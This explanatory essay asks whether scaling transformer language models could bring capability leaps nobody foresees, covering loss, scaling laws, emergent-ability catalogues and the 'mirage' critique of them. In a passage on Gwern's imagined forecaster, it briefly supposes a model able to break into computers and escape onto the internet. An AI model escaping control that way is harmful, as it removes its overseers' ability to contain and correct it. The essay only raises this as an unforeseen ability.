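# Could scaling transformer language models produce a leap in capability that nobody foresees?

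## What scale, loss and suddenness mean

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Almost all of them use a design from 2017 called the transformer, and all are first trained to predict the next piece of a text. Their predictions improve when companies train larger models on more text with more computation, which is called scaling. Researchers can calculate fairly well beforehand how much the predictions will improve, but they mostly cannot say which new abilities will come with the improvement.

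That gap has led to a long argument over whether scaling could bring an unforeseen leap, meaning a large rise in an important ability that forecasters did not expect and that comes with a small gain in scale or within a short time. Some researchers think such a leap could come without warning. Others think that progress is smooth and apparent jumps come from how people measure it, or that scaling will hit limits before it produces a leap. Some think nobody understands these models well enough to be confident either way. People on different sides often use the same words for different things, so the terms need to be defined first.

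### From tokens to probabilities

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives the example "So long and thanks for". A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "of" almost zero.

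To compute these probabilities, the program turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, one operation, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and another transforms each list separately. The parameters are the numbers that determine what the layers compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. To generate text, the program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

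The parameters begin as random numbers, and pretraining makes them useful. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon used around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and is told the right answer after every wrong guess. In pretraining, the passage is trillions of tokens long, and many of the tokens come from the web. At each position, the training program checks the probability the model gave to the token that came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable.

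Nobody specifies any abilities in this procedure. But a model cannot reliably finish "The square root of 4 is" without some arithmetic, or at least a memorised answer, and finishing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" requires a fact about Virginia Woolf. The engineers find out which abilities the model has by testing it afterwards.

### Loss and perplexity

Loss puts a number on how good the predictions are. Take a text of n tokens, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that really came. Then

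L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total before averaging, while one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers normally measure loss on text kept out of the training data, because a model can do well on its training text just by memorising it.

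Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose (the numbers here are made up) that after "I" a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1, then "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.02. The three penalties are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, and their average, the loss, is 2.30. A better model that gave "chocolate" 0.16 and the other two words the same probabilities would have a loss of 1.61.

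Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it gives the same information on another scale, and a chart of "log-perplexity" is a chart of loss. The weaker model in the example has a perplexity of 10 and the better one a perplexity of 5. Raschka treats the comparison between a perplexity of 10 and a choice among ten equally likely tokens as only an intuition, because the real uncertainty varies a great deal from one position to the next. People in the field use the terms "loss" and "perplexity" almost interchangeably, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, does in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

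The whole improvement in the chocolate example came from one word. In a real test, loss is an average over a very large number of tokens. A model could go from hopeless to excellent at predicting a rare kind of token, such as the digits in the answers to sums, and the loss would hardly change.

Losses are also hard to compare. A low loss on news articles doesn't guarantee a low loss on computer code, and two models that split text into tokens differently are predicting different things, so their losses per token can't be compared directly. One remedy is to count the bits of information a model needs per byte of raw text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) did this for three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, on English news that appeared after the models' release. The model with 0.6 billion parameters needed 0.80 bits per byte, the one with 4 billion needed 0.66, and the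 one with 14 billion needed 0.60. The ordinary compression program gzip needed 3.03. Each increase in model size helped, but the second helped less than the first.

### Three ways to spend computation

Companies can also spend computation on training a model after pretraining. Developers usually start with examples of instructions and good responses, and with pairs of answers of which people preferred one. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the training program makes the steps that led to right answers more likely. Jurafsky and Martin's sample problem is to work out how many slices a boy eats when he has two large pizzas and two small ones (48). Mathematics and programming suit this kind of training because a computer can mark the answers.

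The third place is at the time of use, when the parameters no longer change. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. Each token requires a run through the network, so a longer chain means more computation on the question. Earlier models could benefit from this without special training. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of asking a model to "think step by step", which can make it much better at mathematics. Researchers call this elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out an ability the model already has. The tests a developer runs on the day training ends may therefore understate what the model can do.

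People often use "scaling" to cover pretraining, later training and reasoning, but the well-established formulas describe only pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post on OpenAI's own loss figures, points out that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. It attributes nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to later training and reasoning. If that is right, someone who tracked only the loss over those years would have concluded that little was changing.

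### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text. These two terms shrink slowly as N and D grow, respectively.

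Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69, A at 406.4 and B at 410.7, with exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. They then trained a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Ten times the parameters cuts the second term by a factor of 2.2, and ten times the tokens cuts the third by 1.9:

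1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

The computation for training is roughly 6 × N × D, so the larger model takes about a hundred times as much. The typical probability (the geometric mean) given to the right token is about 16% for the larger model, compared with about 14% for the smaller one. How much that improvement matters depends entirely on which tokens improved, which the formula doesn't show.

The fit later needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original constants did not match the data well, because the fitting software had stopped too early and the printed exponents had been rounded to too few decimal places. With the corrected constants, the predicted losses for the same two models are about 1.97 and 1.89, so a hundredfold increase in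 computation lowers the loss by 0.09 rather than the 0.12 predicted by the original fit.

The corrected value of E is 1.82, so the original fit's predicted loss for the larger model, 1.81, is lower than a model of any size could reach under the corrected fit. The difference is well within the error on E, so not much can be concluded from it. Still, the larger model has more than forty times as many parameters as any model in the experiments, and at that size two fits to largely the same data already disagree about how much further loss can fall.

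The correction did not change the practical advice that parameters and data should grow in step, at around 20 tokens per parameter. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), which recovered the data from the published chart again, supports that advice and disputes only the precision the original paper claimed for it. Before 2022, companies had mostly been adding parameters. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, a quarter of the size, used about the same computation and beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

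So the number of parameters is a poor measure of scale by itself. It has since become a worse one because the 20-to-1 ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A company that expects heavy use of a model has reason to train a smaller one for longer, since it is cheaper to run.

### Four claims about a sudden ability

Researchers call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. CSET points out that this definition combines suddenness and unpredictability. In ordinary argument, someone who says that an ability "came out of nowhere" may mean any of four things, each of which can be true without the others: that it rises sharply with scale, that it arrived suddenly in calendar time, that it is different in kind from what came before,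 or that nobody expected it.

Three-digit addition is the standard example of a sharp rise with scale. Language models were bad at it up to a certain size, and then their scores jumped. But the chance of getting each single digit right had been climbing smoothly, so a person who tracked the digits could have foreseen the jump. Adding three-digit numbers is hardly a different kind of task from adding two-digit ones. And if a developer trained the next size up only once every three years, the change would look slow when plotted against time.

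An ability can improve suddenly in time without improving suddenly with scale. If a company announces a huge data centre, builds it, and increases its computation a hundredfold in six months when everyone else needs five years, an ability that improves gradually with scale will improve rapidly over those six months, and the announcement makes this predictable. Real cases are harder to interpret. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training computation instead of date. Without it, an outsider cannot tell how much of the speed-up came from better methods and how much from a bigger budget.

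A difference in kind can build up gradually. Suppose that the longest programming job a model can finish grows from a minute to a day over several years, as somebody had forecast. Models would start as tools that suggest the next few lines to a programmer and end up as systems that a manager can hand a project to. Most people would call those two different things, even though the change didn't happen at any single moment.

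An ability can also surprise everybody even if it improves gradually. For years, each new version of a model might get slightly better at identifying a writer's native language from their English, without anyone testing for it. When someone finally does, the result surprises people because they had no expectations about an ability they hadn't thought to measure.

An unforeseen leap requires a surprising improvement in an important ability that is sharp either with scale or over time. It does not require a difference in kind. This is why evidence against one of the four claims often does not refute the others. For example, a smooth curve for accuracy on individual digits is evidence against a sharp change underlying the score, but it does not show that anyone had predicted the score.

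Whether a leap counts as unforeseen also depends on whose expectations we use. Most developments in this field surprise the public, so public surprise is weak evidence. Forecasters are a better test, but they learn from experience. CSET describes a series of forecasting competitions in which researchers in 2021 badly underestimated the following year's models, but came much closer in 2022.

The developer's own staff see measurements that outsiders do not. OpenAI's loss figures for its models since GPT-3.5 became public only in November 2026, and Pachocki writes that the decision to release them took some thought because competitors would learn from them. A jump in capability could therefore surprise every outside forecaster even if the staff had seen it coming for months. When the figures came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the attempt to build advanced AI, made the stronger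 claim that no person on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase). He may be right, but outsiders can hardly check, because companies mostly keep their internal predictions private.

### Capability indexes

Showing that general ability has jumped requires a way to measure it. A single test is a poor measure because it can't show progress while it is too hard for every model or after it becomes too easy. A capability index combines scores from many tests into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI, which describes the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

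The method borrows from item-response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations, and estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. In the simplest version of that theory, the chance of a right answer depends only on ability minus difficulty, through an S-shaped curve. The chance is 12% when ability is two units below difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, and 88% when ability is two units above. Not every model has to be run on every test. If an old model and a newer one share one test, and the newer one shares a harder test with the latest, those shared tests put all three on the same scale.

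Because of this S-shape, a model family whose underlying ability rises steadily will score near zero on a given test at first, then improve quickly, then level off near the top. Anyone who looks only at that test will see a jump.

The ECI scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). A gain of ten points is therefore half the distance between those two models, and it is difficult to describe more concretely. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as a trade-off of combining so many tests. The main alternative, the time horizon of the evaluation group METR, measures ability by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks a model can complete. That is easier to picture but covers a narrower range of work, mostly software. The ECI draws on tests of coding, mathematics, agentic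 tasks (those in which a model acts over many steps), knowledge and writing. A leap in an ability that none of these tests measure would not change the index.

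## The case that a leap could come without warning

People who take an unforeseen leap seriously worry about abilities that no index covers because nobody has named them yet. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) says that a company training a larger model is "buying a mystery box". The company can be confident that it will get valuable new abilities, but it can say very little about which ones.

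Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Scaling lowers loss by an amount that researchers can calculate beforehand. (Observation.)
2. No theory says which abilities a model will have at a given loss. (Observation about what researchers know.)
3. Earlier models had important abilities that nobody had predicted, and people discovered them only after training. (Observation.)
4. Models with a lower loss will have more abilities that nobody has predicted. (Inference from the record.)
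5. One of those abilities could be very important, and it could arrive with a single step down in loss. (Inference.)

The conclusion is only that a leap could happen. Someone can accept all five steps and still think a leap unlikely, because the argument includes no probability. How much the argument should worry anyone depends on how good the evidence of past surprises is, and on whether there is reason to expect future abilities to be big ones.

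### Known loss, unknown abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained such models themselves, made the best-known version of this argument in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They argue that a model's loss can be predictable even when its abilities are not, because loss is an average and any single task is a tiny part of it. Similarly, a season's average weather is easier to forecast than the weather on one day.

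Forecasts of overall performance have held up well. Bowman reports that OpenAI forecast an overall measure of GPT-4's performance by fitting a trend to small models that together took about 0.1% of the resources GPT-4 needed. Ganguli and colleagues think this kind of forecast removes much of the risk of investing in large models. If so, companies will keep paying for lower loss whether or not anyone knows what capabilities will come with it.

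"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" gives three-digit addition as an example of an ability that improves unpredictably with scale. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered correctly less than 1% of the time. The model with 13 billion parameters managed 8%, and the one with 175 billion managed 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. The small Gopher models scored under 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60%.

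These jumps may be less sharp than they look. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained no Gopher model between 7 and 280 billion, so scores may have climbed steadily within those gaps. But a developer that scales up in steps this large can be surprised even if capability grows smoothly with scale.

Ganguli and colleagues also tested their models on a task that they believe no language model should do. They gave the models short descriptions of criminal defendants in Florida and asked which of them would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a program built to score that risk. Neither is a good predictor, and the models also reproduced much of the program's racial bias. But nobody had set out to give a language model this ability, and it would have gone unnoticed without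 testing for it.

Two years later, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) still listed the effect of scale on particular abilities as a gap in scientific knowledge. It also treated the combination of predictable progress and unpredictable details as a source of risk in itself.

### Abilities that people found after training

Bowman gives two examples of abilities more important than adding three-digit numbers, both from GPT-3. One is few-shot learning, picking up a new task from a handful of examples in the prompt. OpenAI apparently discovered how well GPT-3 did this on practical tasks only after training it. The other is chain-of-thought reasoning, doing better on a hard problem by writing out the steps. People discovered this several months after GPT-3 had gone into wide use.

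A researcher who could afford to test only small models could reasonably have concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning and training on written instructions were both useless. In Google's LaMDA family, asking for intermediate steps gave no advantage until the models reached about 68 billion parameters. Chain-of-thought reasoning has since become important enough that today's reasoning models are trained to do it. Training on written instructions made LaMDA models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but it made the 68-billion-parameter model better.

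The chain-of-thought case doesn't quite fit the five steps. GPT-3's loss did not change between its release and the first time someone prompted it to write out its reasoning. The model already had the ability, and people suddenly found a way to elicit it. A leap of this kind could therefore happen without a further drop in loss, which makes the worry broader but less about scaling.

### "More Is Different"

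Even a good record of surprises could end. To explain why it should continue, people often cite Anderson's (1972) essay on physics, *More Is Different*. Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys a few fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and work out what large collections of matter would do.

One of his illustrations compares molecules of increasing size. Ammonia is a pyramid that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and turns inside out at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had seen it turn at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does. The same laws govern all of these molecules, but sugar permanently keeps a lopsided shape that ammonia cannot keep for any length of time. Superconductivity was harder to explain. Physicists had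 all the fundamental laws they needed for 30 years before anyone succeeded.

Similarly, engineers can read every parameter of a language model and repeat every calculation, but they still cannot derive what the model will be able to do. Anderson was cautious about such comparisons. He wrote that there may be no useful parallel between how complexity appears in simple physical systems and how it appears in biology and culture.

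In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, Steinhardt (2022) applied the idea to AI. He gave examples in which more of the same thing produces something new. Packing enough uranium together starts a nuclear reaction that a small amount would not, and a highway that easily carries ten thousand cars jams for an hour with twenty thousand. He then listed four such changes in machine learning, from about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. Because the changes were coming closer together, he argued, people who forecast by extending trends should expect those trends to break more and more often.

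Four examples are too few to support a trend, and Steinhardt conceded that his list probably suffered from selection and from a bias toward recent events. The first two also differ in kind, because they concern how cheaper storage and faster computers changed the methods researchers could use. Uranium is an awkward example too. Physicists estimated how much of it a bomb would need before anyone had built one, so people with the right theory can foresee a sharp threshold. The analogy with physics makes sudden changes plausible, but the lack of a theory to predict them would make them surprising.

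### The 2022 catalogue

Later that year, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a research programme. They were mostly at Google, and the usual definition of an emergent ability is theirs. On a chart, the score of such an ability stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above it. They gathered examples from published work and noted the training computation at which each appeared, counted in single arithmetic operations. Three of them show the range:

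| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Solving mathematical word problems better by writing out steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-3 failed the last of these tests, Word in Context. Its developers suspected the model's design or training, and suggested using a network that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which has the same basic design as GPT-3. The version with 62 billion parameters used about as much computation as GPT-3, and the version with 540 billion used almost nine times as much. The larger version passed, so GPT-3's developers had mistaken a lack of scale for a flaw in the design.

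Wei and colleagues also went through BIG-Bench, a collection of tests contributed by many researchers. Two members of the team sorted all 210 tasks by hand. They classed 67 as emergent and 58 as improving smoothly, and on 45 no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, for instance because results were too noisy or got worse with scale. The sorting required judgement, since no rule defines how close to chance is "near-random". Even with the results in front of them, the team found no clear pattern in which kinds of ability appear suddenly. A fairly low share of the arithmetic tasks were emergent, although arithmetic had supplied some of the first examples.

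Wei and colleagues acknowledged that a strict test can hide gradual progress. On six emergent tasks, they found that small models were assigning better probabilities to the right answers while their scores stayed at chance. Critics soon built a general objection on this point, but Wei and colleagues had already argued that nobody could use the hidden progress to predict when scores would rise sharply.

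The other weakness is that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance where GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA had failed, despite having fewer parameters and using less training computation. Better data may have been the reason. Instruction following first worked at 68 billion parameters, and another group soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. A threshold like 10²³ operations therefore describes particular models of around 2022 more than the ability itself. An ability can also appear when somebody improves the training data, without any increase in scale.

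These models are long obsolete, and later ones can do many of the tasks that all of them failed, including Python programming. The catalogue is weaker evidence for a future leap than its fame suggests. Wei and colleagues judged unpredictability from the shape of a curve and had no forecasts to compare with the results, so they had little support for concluding that these abilities cannot be predicted. Most of the tasks are also small, such as guessing a film from a row of emojis or spotting irony, so dozens of surprises on them make a large leap more believable but are not examples of one.

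### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous writer who follows the field closely, gave a reason to expect large surprises. Gwern argued that once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks on ever more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear by itself because it helps with prediction. A network can begin by memorising sums, which is easier at first. But it cannot memorise every sum on the internet, so with enough text and training, a network that can add will predict better than one that relies on memorised answers.

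Gwern then describes what a model learns as its prediction error falls, using rough figures meant only as illustration. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits to encode each character of text. Learning which letters are common brings this to about 5 bits, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. After that the gains become tiny. Always matching "she" to a woman's name saves less than 0.02 bits per character, and remembering that a character in a story has died saves less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. People need about 0.7 bits per character. Gwern argues that the remaining gap between a model and people must include the hardest things in the text, such as following an argument or working out what someone is plotting.

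If that is right, later reductions in loss should bring more important abilities than earlier ones of the same size, and we should expect the final step of the argument, not just consider it possible. Gwern also gives reasons for doubt, including the serious one that a model could lower its loss for a very long time by absorbing more facts and never learn to reason. Perfect prediction may require understanding, but we can't infer from that the order in which a real model learns things, or how much of a particular drop in loss comes from understanding.

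Gwern's essay puts GPT-2's loss at 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, a fall of about half. But the first figure is in bits and the second uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was about a quarter. If anything, the correction strengthens the argument, because a smaller drop brought the same new abilities. The scaling law of the time predicted that a thousand times GPT-3's computation would lower the loss to 1.24 on the same scale. Gwern asks what that drop would bring, answers "I don't know", and adds that nobody else seems to know either. According to a later footnote, by December 2020 almost no researcher had been willing to say publicly which abilities would appear at which size.

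Gwern returned to the point in late 2021, in an online argument that grew out of a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Another participant had posted a chart on which GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend in perplexity. Gwern replied with an imagined conversation between a questioner and a forecaster who draws such charts. The forecaster can extend the line, but doesn't know at what perplexity a model could break into computers and escape onto the internet, when few-shot learning should have appeared, or which ability comes next. The forecaster can easily work out the cost of the computation, but not how much money a further small improvement would earn. Asked what a model with ten trillion parameters would be like, the forecaster can say only that the perplexity "gets pretty low".

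The conversation effectively mocks people who treat a smooth line as an answer to every question about abilities, but it is weaker evidence that abilities can't be predicted. Gwern complains that hardly anyone had written forecasts down, which doesn't show that forecasts would have failed. In 2021, it was still possible that abilities seemed unpredictable only because few people had studied how they relate to loss.

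### Does it matter whether this is "emergence"?

Wei and colleagues took the word "emergence" from the tradition that Anderson started, and some scientists in that tradition object to how they use it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a surprising jump on a test is not emergence in the sense used in complexity science. In that field, a property is emergent when a system has organised itself so that a much simpler description is enough to predict its behaviour. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and mass without following individual molecules. The change that makes the simpler description possible does not have to be abrupt or surprising.

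By this standard, researchers can show emergence only by finding a compact mechanism inside the network that explains an ability and lets them ignore the individual parameters. One candidate is a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves and seemed to form an internal picture of the board. That result did not involve scaling up the model. Krakauer and colleagues consider even this evidence weak, since another study found something closer to a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

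They also distrust the comparison with freezing water. Temperature is a single quantity, whereas "scale" combines billions of parameters with a huge body of human writing. Water molecules are simple and alike, and order among them comes from their interactions, but a language model takes in order that people have already put into text. If training on enough text has in effect programmed an ability into the model, they see no reason to call it emergent. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) largely accept the stricter standard. They say that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense, and that researchers have not yet tested most of the 137 abilities in Wei's fullest list for an internal mechanism.

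Part of this objection would hold whatever term we used. Anyone who calls an ability a surprise assumes that it is new, that smaller models lacked it, and that the training text gave no reason to expect it. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has conclusively verified any of these assumptions. If a model passes a test because it has seen similar questions, it has not made a leap in capability, even if its score rises sharply.

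Without the word "emergence", the argument loses its support from physics, because the behaviour of magnets and boiling water doesn't show that language models must have thresholds. But Krakauer and colleagues concede that there is still no theory for predicting which tasks language models will master just by growing, and which would need a change in how the network is organised. One of their examples also supports the case for a leap without warning. A computer program that lacks its last component may fail completely, then work once somebody adds that component. They use the example to show that a sudden improvement need not be emergence, but anyone relying on the program's failure would be just as unprepared.

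In the language-model literature, an emergent ability is one that nobody could predict, whereas in complexity science, emergence is what makes a complicated system predictable in simple terms. If researchers found this second kind of emergence in language models, they would have part of the theory they now lack, and the case for an unforeseen leap depends on that lack.

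## The case that progress is smooth and jumps come from measurement

The abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue appeared as sudden jumps in test scores, which depend on how answers are marked as well as on the model. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the marking alone could account for the jumps. On their account, accuracy on individual tokens improves smoothly as models get larger, but scores jump when researchers give credit only for a perfect answer. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main AI conferences.

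### From tokens to whole answers

Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and that a mistake on one token makes mistakes on the others neither more nor less likely. An answer of n tokens is then fully right with probability pⁿ, because every token has to be right. The average number of wrong tokens is n × (1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
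|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

From the first row to the second, errors fall by three per answer and the strict score rises by 11 points. From the third row to the fourth, errors fall by less than one per answer, but the score rises by 55 points.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scaling through the loss. If L is the loss on each token of the answer, then p is e^(−L), and the chance of a perfect answer is e^(−nL). For illustration, they assume that L falls as a power of the number of parameters, N:

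L = (N/c)^a

where c and a are constants and a is negative. Suppose (these numbers are made up) that L starts at 0.8 and halves every time the model gets ten times larger. Over four tenfold increases, the chance of getting a token right goes from 45% to 67%, 82%, 90% and 95%. The chance of getting all ten right goes from 0.03% to 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%. The first series flattens out while the second is still taking off.

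A short test can make a gradual improvement look like a sudden take-off. A model that gets 0.1% of questions right on average has about an 82% chance of getting none right on a 200-question test, so its score will probably appear as zero on the chart. The wide gaps in size between the largest models also make the take-off look sharper.

Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the answer may be a single token. The usual marking rule gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and nothing otherwise. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from no credit to full credit. The Brier score, which squares the difference between 1 and that probability, only moves from 0.26 to 0.24. But the score on a whole test jumps only if many questions cross the halfway mark at about the same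 model size, and the marking rule doesn't explain why they would.

### Re-marking the old tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested arithmetic on the four GPT-3 models that outsiders could query, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. When only a perfect answer counted, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. The team then re-marked the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly from the smallest model to the largest. With more test questions, even the strict score was above chance for every model, and it fell with answer length roughly as pⁿ predicts.

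Four models is a small sample for establishing a smooth curve, especially when the largest is 26 times the size of the next. A model can also get partial credit without knowing how to carry, because it can often work out the first digit of a sum from the first digits of the two numbers. Edit distance could therefore fall steadily even if the ability to add appeared suddenly.

Most of the other models in the debate were closed to outsiders, so the team used published BIG-Bench results for them. They reasoned that an ability that really appears at a certain size should appear under any sensible way of marking. To look for jumps, they divided the full range of a model family's scores on a task by the typical change in score between neighbouring sizes, which gives a high number when one change is much bigger than the rest. At most 5 of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench's contributors preferred showed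 any sign of emergence. In Wei's hand-labelled list, 4 metrics did, and two of them, the multiple-choice marking just described and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities. Exact string match gives credit only when the output is identical to the expected answer.

The 92% figure would mean less if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics anyway. A further check is better evidence because it kept the task and the model family fixed. The team took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped under multiple-choice marking and scored them with Brier scores instead, and the jumps disappeared. They also warned that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, some will jump by chance. The paper's figures of at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give roughly 88,000 combinations, not the million it states, but that is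 still enough to expect some chance jumps.

Finally, they tried to produce jumps on purpose. They chose image tasks because they knew of no reports of sudden abilities there. In one experiment, small networks compressed photographs and then reconstructed them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a metric that counted only the photographs whose error was below a fixed cutoff. Under this metric, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly as the networks grew. They got similar results with handwritten characters and digits by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

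These experiments show that a choice of metric can create a jump, but not that it did so for any particular language task. The paper's claims also became more modest between versions. The May 2023 preprint concluded that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the final version, it was "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities", and others might really appear abruptly. Both versions include a disclaimer that the paper doesn't show that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. People who cite the paper as proof that leaps can't happen are making a claim closer to what Schaeffer said in the interview than to what the paper concluded.

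### When only a perfect answer counts

For some tasks, the strict score measures what people want, because a proof with one false step is invalid and a program that crashes when it starts is useless, however many of its lines are right. ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of Stanford slides named after the paper they discuss, raises this doubt about the whole approach. According to the slides, it is unclear whether many of the abilities people care about depend smoothly on the probabilities of individual tokens.

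Even when a model's error rate per step falls steadily, its usefulness can change dramatically. Take a job of 1,000 steps, all of which have to be right. A model that gets 99% of steps right will finish the job 0.004% of the time. At 99.9% it will finish 37% of the time, and at 99.99%, 90% of the time. Someone who tried each new model on this job would see them go from almost always failing to usually succeeding, and wouldn't much care that the error rate per step had been falling steadily.

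How sudden this would be depends on how fast the error rate falls as models grow. Under the assumed power law, making the job longer moves the rise to larger models but does not make it steeper on a chart where each step to the right multiplies the model's size by ten. With the made-up rate used above, in which loss halves for every tenfold increase in size, raising a score from 10% to 90% would take a model nearly 30,000 times larger, so a company would be very unlikely to miss the rise.

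Real scores have risen much faster. Under the formula, GPT-3's jump from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition means that the loss on the answer's tokens fell to about an eleventh of what it was, whatever the length of the answer. In the original Chinchilla formula, the same increase in size, about thirteenfold, would cut the part of the loss that depends on parameters by a factor of only 2.4. So the error on sums may well have followed a smooth curve, but that curve was far steeper than the one for text in general, and someone who knew only the curve for general text would have badly misjudged when GPT-3 would learn to add.

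People who think progress is smooth can reply that the right curve would have given enough warning. A researcher could measure p on small models, extend the line, and raise the result to the power n. This is a good reason to track partial credit. But Schaeffer and colleagues applied their smooth metrics to jumps that were already known, and did not forecast the abilities of any model that had yet to be trained. Critics of the paper asked how anyone could know beforehand which metric would turn out to be smooth. Its defenders answered, fairly, that partial credit is a natural idea that nobody had to invent to rescue a theory, since the Brier score dates from 1950. Still, a metric's predictive value has to be shown by using it to make a forecast, and later work examined why task scores remain hard to predict. Quanta Magazine reported at the time that other scientists did not think the paper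 had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

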